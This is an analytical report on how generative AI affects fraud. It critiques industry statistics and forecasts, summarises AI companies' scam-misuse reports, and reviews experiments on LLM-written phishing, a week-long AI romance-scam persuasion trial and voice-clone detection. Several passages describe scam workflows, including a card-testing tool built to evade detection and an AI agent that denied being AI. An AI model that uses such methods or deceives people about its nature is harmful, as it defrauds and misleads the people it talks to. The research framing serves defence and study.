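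According to TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026), the company's clients suspected fraud in 8.3 per cent of attempts to open an account worldwide in 2025, up 18 per cent from the year before. For people in the United States, the share was 3.8 per cent. LexisNexis Risk Solutions gives a similar worldwide figure of one in 11. TransUnion's measure is broader than synthetic-identity fraud. It includes attempts that clients refused for breaking company policy, so it is not a count of synthetic identities, let alone of generated media.

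Across all transactions, TransUnion's suspected fraud rate fell to 3.8 per cent, the lowest since its series began in 2022. The company warns that criminals may be evading detection. That is possible, but if a rise is taken to mean more fraud and a fall to mean better-hidden fraud, no result could be evidence that defenders are gaining. Like Pindrop, both companies sell protection against the threats they measure.

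### Testing whether generated media works better

Criminals were creating synthetic identities long before image generators, so a count of attacks cannot establish that the new tools work better than the old ones. That requires a success rate:

Success rate = synthetic applicants accepted ÷ all synthetic applicants

If a lender accepts 100 of 1,000 synthetic applicants in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next, its losses will probably rise by about half, even though the success rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. Cheap generated documents could have this effect by encouraging more attempts, even if each document were less convincing than a good conventional forgery.

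A lender could estimate the success rate by keeping the documents and videos from every application. After a year or two, many of the synthetic customers it accepted would have defaulted. It could then recheck all the files with one version of its detection software and compare how often it had accepted generated media and ordinary forgeries. Refused applicants would be harder to classify because they have no loans to default on, so the lender would have to identify the synthetic ones from their details alone. More skilled criminals might also prefer generated media, which would make it look more effective than it is.

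A controlled test would avoid that problem. Testers could submit AI-generated and conventional forgeries for otherwise identical invented applicants and compare how often the lender accepted each. In Britain, losses from card applications with stolen or fake documents have roughly halved since 2023, which at least suggests that generated documents have not overwhelmed the checks there.

### What "$5.47 per dollar" measures

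*AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) reported the latest results of an annual LexisNexis Risk Solutions survey. The $5.47 is the total cost to American financial firms for each dollar that fraudsters take, and despite the headline, it covers all fraud, with or without AI. The extra $4.47 consists of further expenses, which in the company's *True Cost of Fraud Goes Far Beyond Face Value Lost* (2023) included fines, fees and the cost of investigations.

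Randall writes that the cost per dollar lost to fraud has "never been higher" and compares it with $4.00 in 2021. But LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America’s Financial Institutions $5* (2025) gave $5.75 for American financial services and $5.38 for American lenders. The cost fell by about 5 per cent if the $5.47 covers the same firms as the $5.75, but it may have changed little if the $5.47 combines both groups. The sample also shrank, from 507 executives in 2025 to 319 in 2026.

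This ratio can rise even when a bank is better off. Suppose a bank loses $10 million to fraud and spends $40 million on related costs, for a total of $5 per dollar lost. If it halves its fraud losses and the related costs stay the same, the total falls from $50 million to $45 million, but the cost per dollar lost rises to $9.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis True Cost of Fraud Study 2026 North America* (2026) reports separately on AI. American organisations estimated that 19 per cent of fraud losses involved AI-generated techniques, and Canadian organisations estimated 25 per cent. These are executives' impressions, and, like the FBI's AI-related total, they can include money that criminals would have stolen without AI.

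Its results on defence are also hard to interpret. About 56 per cent of respondents said they used AI against synthetic identities and account takeover, but the figure does not separate generative models from predictive ones. Perceived effectiveness was 89 per cent among organisations with mainly automated fraud programmes and 61 per cent among those with mainly manual ones. The organisations rated themselves, and those that can afford automation may differ in other ways. About 56 per cent of respondents also said their fraud controls had driven more customers away.

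### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicts that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's annual report for generative AI risk. They then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for fraudsters' adoption of AI. The Daily Hodl (2024) gives the base forecast as $30 billion, so the $40 billion appears to be the aggressive one.

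The forecast's starting figure clearly includes fraud committed without generative AI, although The Daily Hodl describes the whole $40 billion as generative AI fraud. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that Equipment Finance News gives for all American fraud losses in 2023, in an article that quotes one of the forecast's authors. The chart in the Korean edition, Deloitte's *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험* (2024), has a separate series for losses without generative AI fraud. AI's predicted contribution is the gap between that series and each scenario, so it must be less than $40 billion.

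So far the total is roughly on course. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion would put 2025 losses at about $22 billion, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But reported losses were already growing faster than this before ChatGPT came out, so the match is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

Business email compromise is a better test because Deloitte singled it out as a crime that generative AI would let fraudsters commit on a larger scale. The FBI recorded about $2.7 billion in losses from it in 2022, and in Deloitte's aggressive scenario, losses from email fraud using generative AI reach $11.5 billion by 2027. In 2025 the FBI recorded $3.0 billion in losses from all business email compromise, whether or not it involved AI. Even that total would have to nearly quadruple in two years to match the scenario.

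Deloitte later forecast that American APP fraud losses would rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. The $3.3 billion difference comes closer to isolating AI's effect, but it leaves out the growth Deloitte expects generative AI to cause in the baseline.

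## What AI companies and fraud practitioners observe

AI companies can read what fraudsters type into their models, which banks and police rarely can. They can also see honest users asking whether a message is a scam. In autumn 2025 OpenAI used both kinds of record to compare the two sides directly.

### Three scam checks for every scam use

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from the previous month, estimated that people worldwide sent about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. Neither document explains how OpenAI arrived at its figure, and the company's scam reports of February and July 2026 give no newer ratio.

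OpenAI has also worded the ratio in different ways. The October report compares how often people use ChatGPT for each purpose. According to the newsletter, three people protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse the model. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), a summary of an OpenAI event, compares "scam-detection interactions" with scammers' attempts. The unit matters because someone worried about a text might send three messages about it, while a scam worker who uses ChatGPT to translate all day might send hundreds. The newsletter and the recap also drop the words "up to", so the upper limit reads like a typical value. If the ratio and the 15 million messages count the same thing, scammers send ChatGPT at least 5 million messages a month.

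Scam checks are easier to count than scam use. A user who asks "Is this a scam?" has stated the purpose, but a scammer's request to translate a friendly message looks like anyone else's. OpenAI writes that a meaningful share of the harmful activity it investigates falls into this "gray zone", so its investigators look for patterns in an account's behavior instead of judging single prompts. Unless OpenAI corrects for the scammers it has not identified, its ratio of scam checks to scam use is too high. Some misuse could also be mistaken for a scam check. A network that probably operated from Nigeria had ChatGPT review draft adverts for compliance with a social media platform's terms of service.

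The ratio also covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI increasingly finds that the groups it bans were using several companies' models. One Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Scammers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. Honest people also use other chatbots to check messages for scams, so the ratio across all models could be higher or lower than three. But a scammer banned by OpenAI has a much stronger reason to switch to another model than someone checking a text.

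Criminals can also disguise their use of AI as that of an honest customer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes hackers who stole a business's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Why the ratio cannot show who gains

Even a perfect count would treat each use as equally important. A check prevents a loss only if the answer is right and the person would otherwise have paid, and people who ask are already suspicious. A scammer's single session might produce a text that goes to thousands of phones, or it might translate one reply to one doubtful target. The net effect depends on both the number of uses and what each one changes:

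Net reduction in losses = checks × loss prevented per check − scam uses × loss added per scam use

In a hypothetical month, people check for scams 3,000 times and scammers use the model 1,000 times. Each victim loses $1,000, and one check in 50 prevents a loss.

| | Scammers mostly chat with one target at a time | Scammers mostly write bulk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented by checks | $60,000 | $60,000 |
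| Extra victims because of the model | 20 | 100 |
| Losses added by scam use | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Net effect | $40,000 less fraud | $40,000 more fraud |

In both columns, there are three scam checks for every scam use. The model does net harm if the average scam use adds more than three times the loss that the average check prevents. OpenAI has published neither amount, and both depend on what would have happened without the model. A scammer who would otherwise have used ordinary translation software gains little from ChatGPT, as does a customer who would otherwise have asked her daughter whether a message was a scam.

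Dreazen reports that Jack Stubbs, the OpenAI investigator behind the estimate, argues that giving everyone an easy way to check messages will prevent far more harm than banning scammers. Stubbs may be right, but he is comparing two defences, which doesn't show whether the checks prevent more harm than the scammers cause.

The newsletter cites a September 2025 TrueDot poll of 1,034 American adults, in which 36 per cent had used AI to help spot a scam. Only 16 per cent of older Americans had done so, although they were more worried about scams than adults in general.

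One scam check can protect more than one person if the details reach others. Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* describes Scam.org, an AI-powered site that OpenAI launched with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. People can report scams there, and the alliance can share the details with companies and perhaps the police. If a report leads a phone company to block a number, it may protect thousands of people, but the ratio would still count it as one use.

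### What scam centres did with ChatGPT

OpenAI's case reports are more useful than its ratio because they describe the tasks that scammers gave the model. Translation was the most common. The Cambodian network that posed as law firms mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. OpenAI found that the Date Bait network also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

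Some networks invented multiple characters. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fictional investment experts and social media posts in their voices. Its workers often pasted in what seemed to be messages from targets and asked for a reply in character. Another network texted Americans in bulk and invited them to WhatsApp groups, where about half a dozen accounts chatted about investing. One account played the expert and the others played investors with varying degrees of confidence. According to OpenAI, the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

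Scam centres also used ChatGPT for office work. One in Myanmar used it to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts, and some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 used it to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Helping a gang control trafficked workers would be a serious harm that fraud statistics don't measure.

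OpenAI concluded in 2025 that most of these groups were fitting AI into existing scams and that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort and work at larger scale. Stubbs likewise told Fox News in 2026 that the change was "an evolution rather than a revolution".

Generative AI can make an old scam more damaging. A gang that can suddenly write good Japanese can use the same script on a whole country of new targets. Translation can raise a scammer's profit by increasing the number of replies and reducing the cost of handling each one. OpenAI's finding is good evidence about scammers' methods, but it does not imply that the added losses are small.

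The reports contain little reliable evidence about how much money the scams took. In a job scam that OpenAI first reported in June 2025, many targets were highly sceptical, and the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages asking why people had stopped replying. OpenAI inferred that few targets paid, though some did. Its account of Date Bait is less consistent. In one passage, OpenAI describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the scammers' own unverified messages suggest only that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those messages don't show how many of the targets were defrauded.

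OpenAI also judges that a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches people, however much AI it uses. The importance of targeted adverts in the Date Bait case fits this view, but OpenAI acknowledges that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams. All of its cases come from networks that it caught. A gang that automated everything with an open-weight model would not appear in its reports, so they may understate how far the most capable scammers have changed their methods.

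### Different emphasis at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic (2025) found more technical misuse. One criminal used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers and to build a profile of each victim from the websites they visited. Another used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to maintain an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's software rotated between three services that test whether a card still works, switched automatically when one failed, and spaced out its requests to avoid detection. A third launched a service that supplied synthetic identities.

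Anthropic also investigated a Telegram bot that sold help with romance scams. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic does not say how many of them ran scams or how many victims they had.

OpenAI stresses efficiency, while Anthropic stresses that AI lets people commit crimes for which they lack the skill. Anthropic writes that the card shop's software would typically have required a team of skilled developers. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the companies were partly looking at different criminals. A worker in a scam compound mostly needs fluent messages, whereas someone who sells tools to other fraudsters needs working code. A single supplier could matter more than hundreds of compound workers if many gangs use the product. But Anthropic's claim about needing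 a team is a judgement, and the company offers no comparison with what the same person could build without Claude.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and a French-speaking hacker's shop for stolen cards. The report defines "uplift" as how much more harm criminals caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is the right quantity to measure, but a company's logs record only what happened with AI, so investigators have to judge what would have happened without it. Anthropic also warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so a series of such reports will tend to show misuse growing more sophisticated even if the average fraudster's methods are not.

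Google's language has become stronger. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. This sounds more alarming than Stubbs's "evolution", but Google was mainly describing hackers rather than romance or investment scammers. The two descriptions are also compatible, because a familiar method can be used on an industrial scale.

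### What anti-scam experts expect

AI companies see fraud only where it passes through their products. Investigators, bank staff and researchers who work against scams see other parts of it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops where some of them discussed whether generative AI helps fraudsters or defenders more. "Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for protecting people from harm online.

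The researchers recruited 43 experts and held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each workshop covered one subject (child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism) and had eight to ten participants. The experts first described memorable experiences with generative AI and heard a presentation on how it works. They then listed the changes they expected in their field over the next one to two years and discussed how attackers might use the technology. Finally, the researchers asked the experts to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI effectively reduced harm.

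The anti-scam group expected an existing arms race to speed up. "They get better, we get better," said one participant. Others thought that cheap, easy tools would attract people who had never committed fraud. A scammer who used to message a few targets by hand could oversee a dashboard of chatbots talking to many more. But the anti-scam experts were already using AI against a professional scam industry, and they thought it could also cut defenders' costs and let them work at a larger scale, so they expected the "uneasy balance" between the two sides to survive. They also expected many more victims. Both can be true because, if defenders stop the same share of attempts, losses still grow with the number of attempts.

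Child-safety experts were more worried about their existing defences than scam defenders were. Platforms find known abuse images by matching them against a list of digital fingerprints, and a newly generated image isn't on that list. Scam defenders rely less on recognising exact copies, which may explain why they were more confident.

Across all five subjects, participants broadly expected attackers to gain first and defenders later. They described overstretched teams adapting too slowly, but hoped generative models would eventually help them detect harmful content and investigate whole networks. In fraud, an investigator might use a model to connect the accounts, websites and payment methods behind a scam. The anti-scam experts thought this would also require banks, phone companies, platforms and police to share more data. Nobody said when defenders would gain, so the prediction is hard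 to prove wrong.

Experts like these are a good source on how scams work, which tasks AI speeds up and what holds defenders back, but a much weaker one on the size of the effect. None of the exercises asked for probabilities or sums of money. The participants also heard one another's views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate judgements would be. Kelley and colleagues caution that their findings are not broadly representative and that the workshop design may have influenced what people said. For example, the last exercise required participants to write an optimistic story about AI, which would lead them to describe defenders succeeding with it.

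Four of the five authors work for Google, which sells generative models and benefits if people believe the models help defenders as well as criminals. The workshops took place in Google's offices, and participants knew the company was involved. They still complained that technology companies invest too little in safety, so they evidently felt free to criticise the industry.

The workshops ended a month before OpenAI published its first scam case in February 2025, and most of the one-to-two-year periods that participants considered have now passed. In Britain, banks stopped a larger share of card fraud in 2025 than in 2024, while losses to malicious payees rose by about a third. A forecast that both sides will improve would fit either these results or the opposite ones.

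## Experiments on how much AI helps scammers

Experiments can provide a comparison that company logs and expert opinion lack. Researchers send some people a message written by a generative model and others a message written by a person, then count how many fall for each. A model can help a scammer by persuading a larger share of targets, by reducing the time or money each attempt takes, or by letting someone without the skill run the scam. Researchers need to test these effects separately. If an AI-written email fools as many people as an expert's, it doesn't make the expert more persuasive, but it may save the expert a lot of time, and it greatly helps a beginner who could never have written the expert's email.

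### Clicks on phishing emails

Phishing is the easiest scam to test, because researchers can send a harmless link and record who clicks on it. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early experiment with 112 volunteers, 30 to 44 per cent clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4. The rate was 19 to 28 per cent for generic phishing emails and 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people had written using a set of psychological rules.

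A year later, the gap between AI and experts had apparently closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) studied "spear phishing", which is phishing tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Their software searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personal email. These emails got clicks from 54 per cent of recipients when the software worked alone and 56 per cent when a person could correct its work. An expert's email also got 54 per cent, and an adapted spam message got 12 per cent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment in a journal, so its results don't come from newer models.

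Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between the AI and the expert could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The expert also wrote one good template email about research jobs for the whole group, while each AI email drew on the recipient's own work. A person who had researched each target might have done better.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger sample, the 9,129 employees of a public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three cover stories. About 12.2 per cent of recipients clicked on the AI emails and 10.9 per cent on the human ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The cover story mattered far more than who wrote the email. About 21 per cent clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, and under 5 per cent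 clicked on a job offer. The AI did clearly better only with an email about reserving glasses for a solar eclipse, which 10.3 per cent clicked on, compared with 6.7 per cent for the human version. Since each wrote only one eclipse email, that result is weak evidence about which is generally better.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalised phishing emails on 7,741 staff at a German university, using open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card. The personalised AI emails got clicks from 10.0 per cent of recipients, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic AI email and 4.1 per cent for a standard password-reset message. A senior security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each and using the same kind of public information as the models. These had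 the highest click rate, at 24.2 per cent.

| Study | Participants | Generic email | AI email | Skilled human's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | – | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but this compares different kinds of people. The software could write a personal email only to someone with information online, whereas most of the staff who got generic emails had none. Among the roughly 600 recipients of generic emails who had information online, about 7 per cent clicked on the AI version and 5 per cent on the password message. On this fairer comparison, the click rate for personal AI emails was one and a half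 to two times that for generic emails. The password message also resembled ones from the university's earlier training, so staff may have learned to recognise it.

More personal detail does not always help the scammer. The German staff with the most information online were the least likely to click on a personal email, at 6.3 per cent, compared with more than 12 per cent for the others. Given more material, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift from the facts about the target. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when 180 American workers judged emails by GPT-4o. The emails contained up to four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28 per cent the odds that a worker would choose to open the link, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

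The workers in that survey knew the emails were simulated and only said what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relies on ratings. Its participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for real phishing emails. Such scores help explain why an email works, but they are a poor substitute for counting clicks.

Older people are more worrying targets than university staff. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked on a link. Each person received up to three emails, and the success rate per email was about 4.5 per cent (12 of 268). Nobody received a human-written or generic email for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written phishing can fool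 older people, but not that it fools more of them than ordinary phishing does.

### What each email costs

When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote four personal emails by hand, each took about 34 minutes. Their software produced one for about four cents. To estimate what this saving is worth, they assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of people who click go on to lose money. They borrowed that rate from online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. An email then brings in almost the same amount whoever writes it:

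$136 × 54% × 2.35% ≈ $1.73

At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, half an hour of an expert's time costs $2.74, so the expert loses about a dollar on each email. An AI email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of someone's time, and makes a profit of about $1.58. The AI persuades no more people than the expert, so the extra profit comes from its lower cost. Building the software took about 260 hours, and on these assumptions a scammer would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that cost.

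This calculation overstates the saving on the emails the researchers sent. It counts half an hour of the expert's time for every recipient, although the expert's text went to a group of about 25. Split across the group, the half hour costs 11 cents per recipient, and the expert makes about $1.61 per email, slightly more than the AI. Heiding and colleagues argue that one text would not suit a larger and more varied audience. The German results support this argument, since a single message to everyone did worse there than personal emails.

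How much labour AI saves a scammer therefore depends on how they worked before. Someone who already researched every target by hand can save a lot. A spammer who sent everyone the same message had almost no labour to save, but can now personalise for a few cents and get more clicks.

Czybik and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the models and the researcher both wrote to people individually. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which cost 64 cents at the same Russian wage, or about $2.64 per click. People clicked on the AI emails less than half as often, but each click cost almost nine times less. The researcher would have had to spend 159 hours writing about 1,360 emails to match the 330 clicks that the AI emails received.

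Scammers may do better with a more expensive method when the target is very valuable. The criminals who took €95 million from Fideuram had no reason to care about seven minutes of labour, or even seven weeks, because they needed the method most likely to work on one person. Cheap AI emails matter most in scams that take modest sums from many people, at least while skilled humans remain more persuasive.

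### A week of conversation

Many scams depend on a long relationship, which a one-email experiment cannot test. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers from the scam compounds, also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers from a university community and its wider networks agreed to chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o for supporting tasks. Both followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

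On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of volunteers and the human partners with 18 per cent. The volunteers also reported greater trust in the AI, especially emotional trust, and one called it a "very good listener". They sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

The 46 and 18 per cent correspond to about ten people and four, so the gap is roughly six volunteers. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The higher trust scores are better evidence of the AI's advantage because they don't depend on which app people wanted.

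It is less clear that the AI would beat a professional scammer. The human partners had no experience of fraud, while compound workers may have practised for months under threat of punishment. But a compound worker may be talking to dozens of victims at once, whereas the agent could reply promptly and attentively to every volunteer. If attention explains much of the AI's advantage, real victims might respond to the AI even more strongly than the volunteers did.

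When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because few volunteers had stayed suspicious during the week. One had asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said no. The result suggests that people may notice odd behaviour but not recognise it as a sign of AI until someone tells them what to look for.

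The experiment tested only the middle of a scam. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment cannot show how many strangers would answer a first message. It lasted a week, while real romance scams can last for months. The agent could in principle replace many workers, but the researchers did not compare its running costs with wages, so their result concerns only persuasion.

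### Recognising a voice and noticing a machine

A victim might distrust a cloned voice because it sounds like the wrong person or because it sounds like a machine. A clone can have either problem without the other. A stilted recording may still be recognisable as someone's brother, while a natural-sounding synthetic voice may resemble nobody the listener knows. A caller who claims to be a grandson has to avoid both problems, but one who poses as an unfamiliar bank employee only has to sound human.

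Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used different listeners for the two tests. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial.

| Pair of clips | How often the median listener said "same person" |
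|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

The last row roughly shows how well a scammer might do without AI, by finding an accomplice who happens to sound like the person they want to imitate. The clones did far better, and this is the largest gain in success in any of these experiments. However, a talented mimic might also do better than a similar-sounding stranger, and the listeners were judging voices rather than deciding whether to send money.

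In the second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Anyone who relied on such judgements would therefore hang up on many genuine callers.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This advice is sensible, but the experiment used recordings, and nobody tested it on a live call with a scammer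 applying pressure.

Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in September 2025, also could not reliably tell clones from real recordings. They tended to label the clones human, but overall they did not find them more human than the real voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, from March 2026, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

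These studies probably underestimate how often a cloned voice would go unnoticed on the phone. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, while someone who has just heard that a relative is in prison is distracted by the news.

### Which gains the experiments measured

| Experiment | More success per target? | Lower cost per target? | Access for the unskilled? |
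|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | Compared with an expert's template and spam | Estimated from working time and model fees | Not tested |
| Bethany and colleagues | Compared with a communications professional | Not tested | Indirect evidence |
| Czybik and colleagues | Compared with a researcher and generic emails | Measured | Not tested |
| Francia and colleagues | Compared only different levels of detail | Not tested | Not tested |
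| Heiding and Lermen | No comparison group | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gressel and colleagues | Compared with trained university employees | Not tested | Not tested |
| Barrington and colleagues | Compared with similar-sounding speakers | Not tested | Not tested |

Access is the least studied of the three gains. To measure it, researchers would have to ask beginners to write scam messages, randomly give half of them a generative model, and compare the results. None of these experiments did this. Bethany and colleagues come closest, because GPT-4 matched the professional after receiving only a short description of each email, which a beginner could have typed. But the researchers chose the cover stories with help from the university's security team, who knew which ones had worked for real attackers.

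Voice cloning requires little skill. Barrington and colleagues describe a magician who received $150 to create a fake recording of President Biden for calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. He used a service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The case involved an election rather than fraud, but a scammer could use the same service.

Automating a whole scam was harder. For the phishing and romance experiments, researchers had to write software around their models, and Czybik and colleagues also gave one model extra training. These experiments show what a technically capable gang could do, which may be more than a beginner with a chatbot could manage. Scams would still require less skill if such a gang sold its software, because buyers would not need to understand how it works.

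### From a click to a loss

A victim who only clicks loses nothing. Bethany and colleagues sent people who clicked to a page that asked for a password. Of the 1,052 people who clicked, 463 (44 per cent) entered data. A real thief would then have to use the password, find something to steal and get the money out. Heiding and colleagues estimate a scammer's takings using a single assumed percentage for everything after the click. Their low and high assumptions are 0.6 and 7.9 per cent, so the estimate varies by a factor of 13 even if the click rates are right.

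The AI version of the eclipse email got 55 per cent more clicks than the human one, and 67 per cent more people entered data. Its advantage therefore lasted beyond the click, even though a better email could attract more cautious people who turn back when the next page asks for a password. There is no similar evidence for payments, and installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is a much smaller commitment than sending that friend your savings.

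None of the experiments included a bank that could block a payment. Heiding and Lermen interviewed an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on one of their emails. He told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. By their measure, both scams would count as successes, although the real scammers got nothing from him. The two large university experiments also let their emails bypass the spam filters, so they measured how people respond to emails that reach them, not how many emails would get through.

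Click rates from one group are a poor guide to another. The personal AI emails had a click rate of 54 per cent among the American volunteers and 10 per cent among the German staff. The volunteers had signed up to receive marketing emails, which would have made an unexpected message seem normal. The German staff had received a phishing warning and training material a week before the test began. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because both groups have the same background, but a different background could still change the result. A warning about misspelt password requests, for example, would protect people from generic phishing more than from a polite invitation to a conference in their own field.

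The results also understate what scammers can do with current models, because the experiments used old or small ones. The phishing and romance experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and even Francia and colleagues, who published in September 2026, used GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles of the targets.

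Newer models have more room to improve persuasion than cost. When an email costs three cents, a better model can save a scammer at most three cents on it, while the German university's AI emails would have to become nearly two and a half times as effective to match the researcher's. The improvement between 2023 and 2024 suggests that models can close such a gap, but it is difficult to say how fast, because the two experiments used different emails and volunteers. Part of the apparent catching up also came from a fall in the human experts' success rate, from at least 69 per cent to 54 per cent.

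In all of these experiments, only the attacker had AI. Some targets might have avoided the scam if they had pasted the email into a chatbot or if their phone company had screened the call. The results are good evidence that generative models can make scams cheaper and sometimes more persuasive, but measuring whether AI helps fraudsters or defenders more would require an experiment in which the targets had AI too.

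## How well detection works in tests and in deployed systems

Researchers usually test defences separately from scams, by giving software a mixture of real and fake recordings and counting its mistakes. The best detectors of cloned voices now make very few mistakes on some of these tests and a great many on others. When banks use such detectors, nearly all the callers are genuine, so even a detector that rarely flags a genuine caller can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

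### Training and scoring a detector

A synthetic-speech detector scores how likely it is that a machine produced the speech in a recording, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector is trained on the output of generative models but is not a generative model itself, so a bank that uses it to catch cloned voices has not gained from generative AI.

The Amphion Team (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, describes a typical current design. An encoder that has already learned from ordinary speech turns the recording into a long series of numbers. A second stage condenses the series into a single summary, and a small classifier turns the summary into a probability. During training, the software receives a penalty for each recording:

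Penalty = −log(probability given to the correct answer)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.01 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent, and 4.6 when it gives that answer 1 per cent. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the average penalty, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

The choice of recordings matters a lot. One of the team's sources contains 2.3 million fakes and another only 22,800. To keep the larger collections from dominating, the team draws 1,000 fakes from each speech generator in every round and matches them with an equal number of real recordings. It also degrades about half the recordings with echo, background music, phone compression or gaps like those on a bad internet call.

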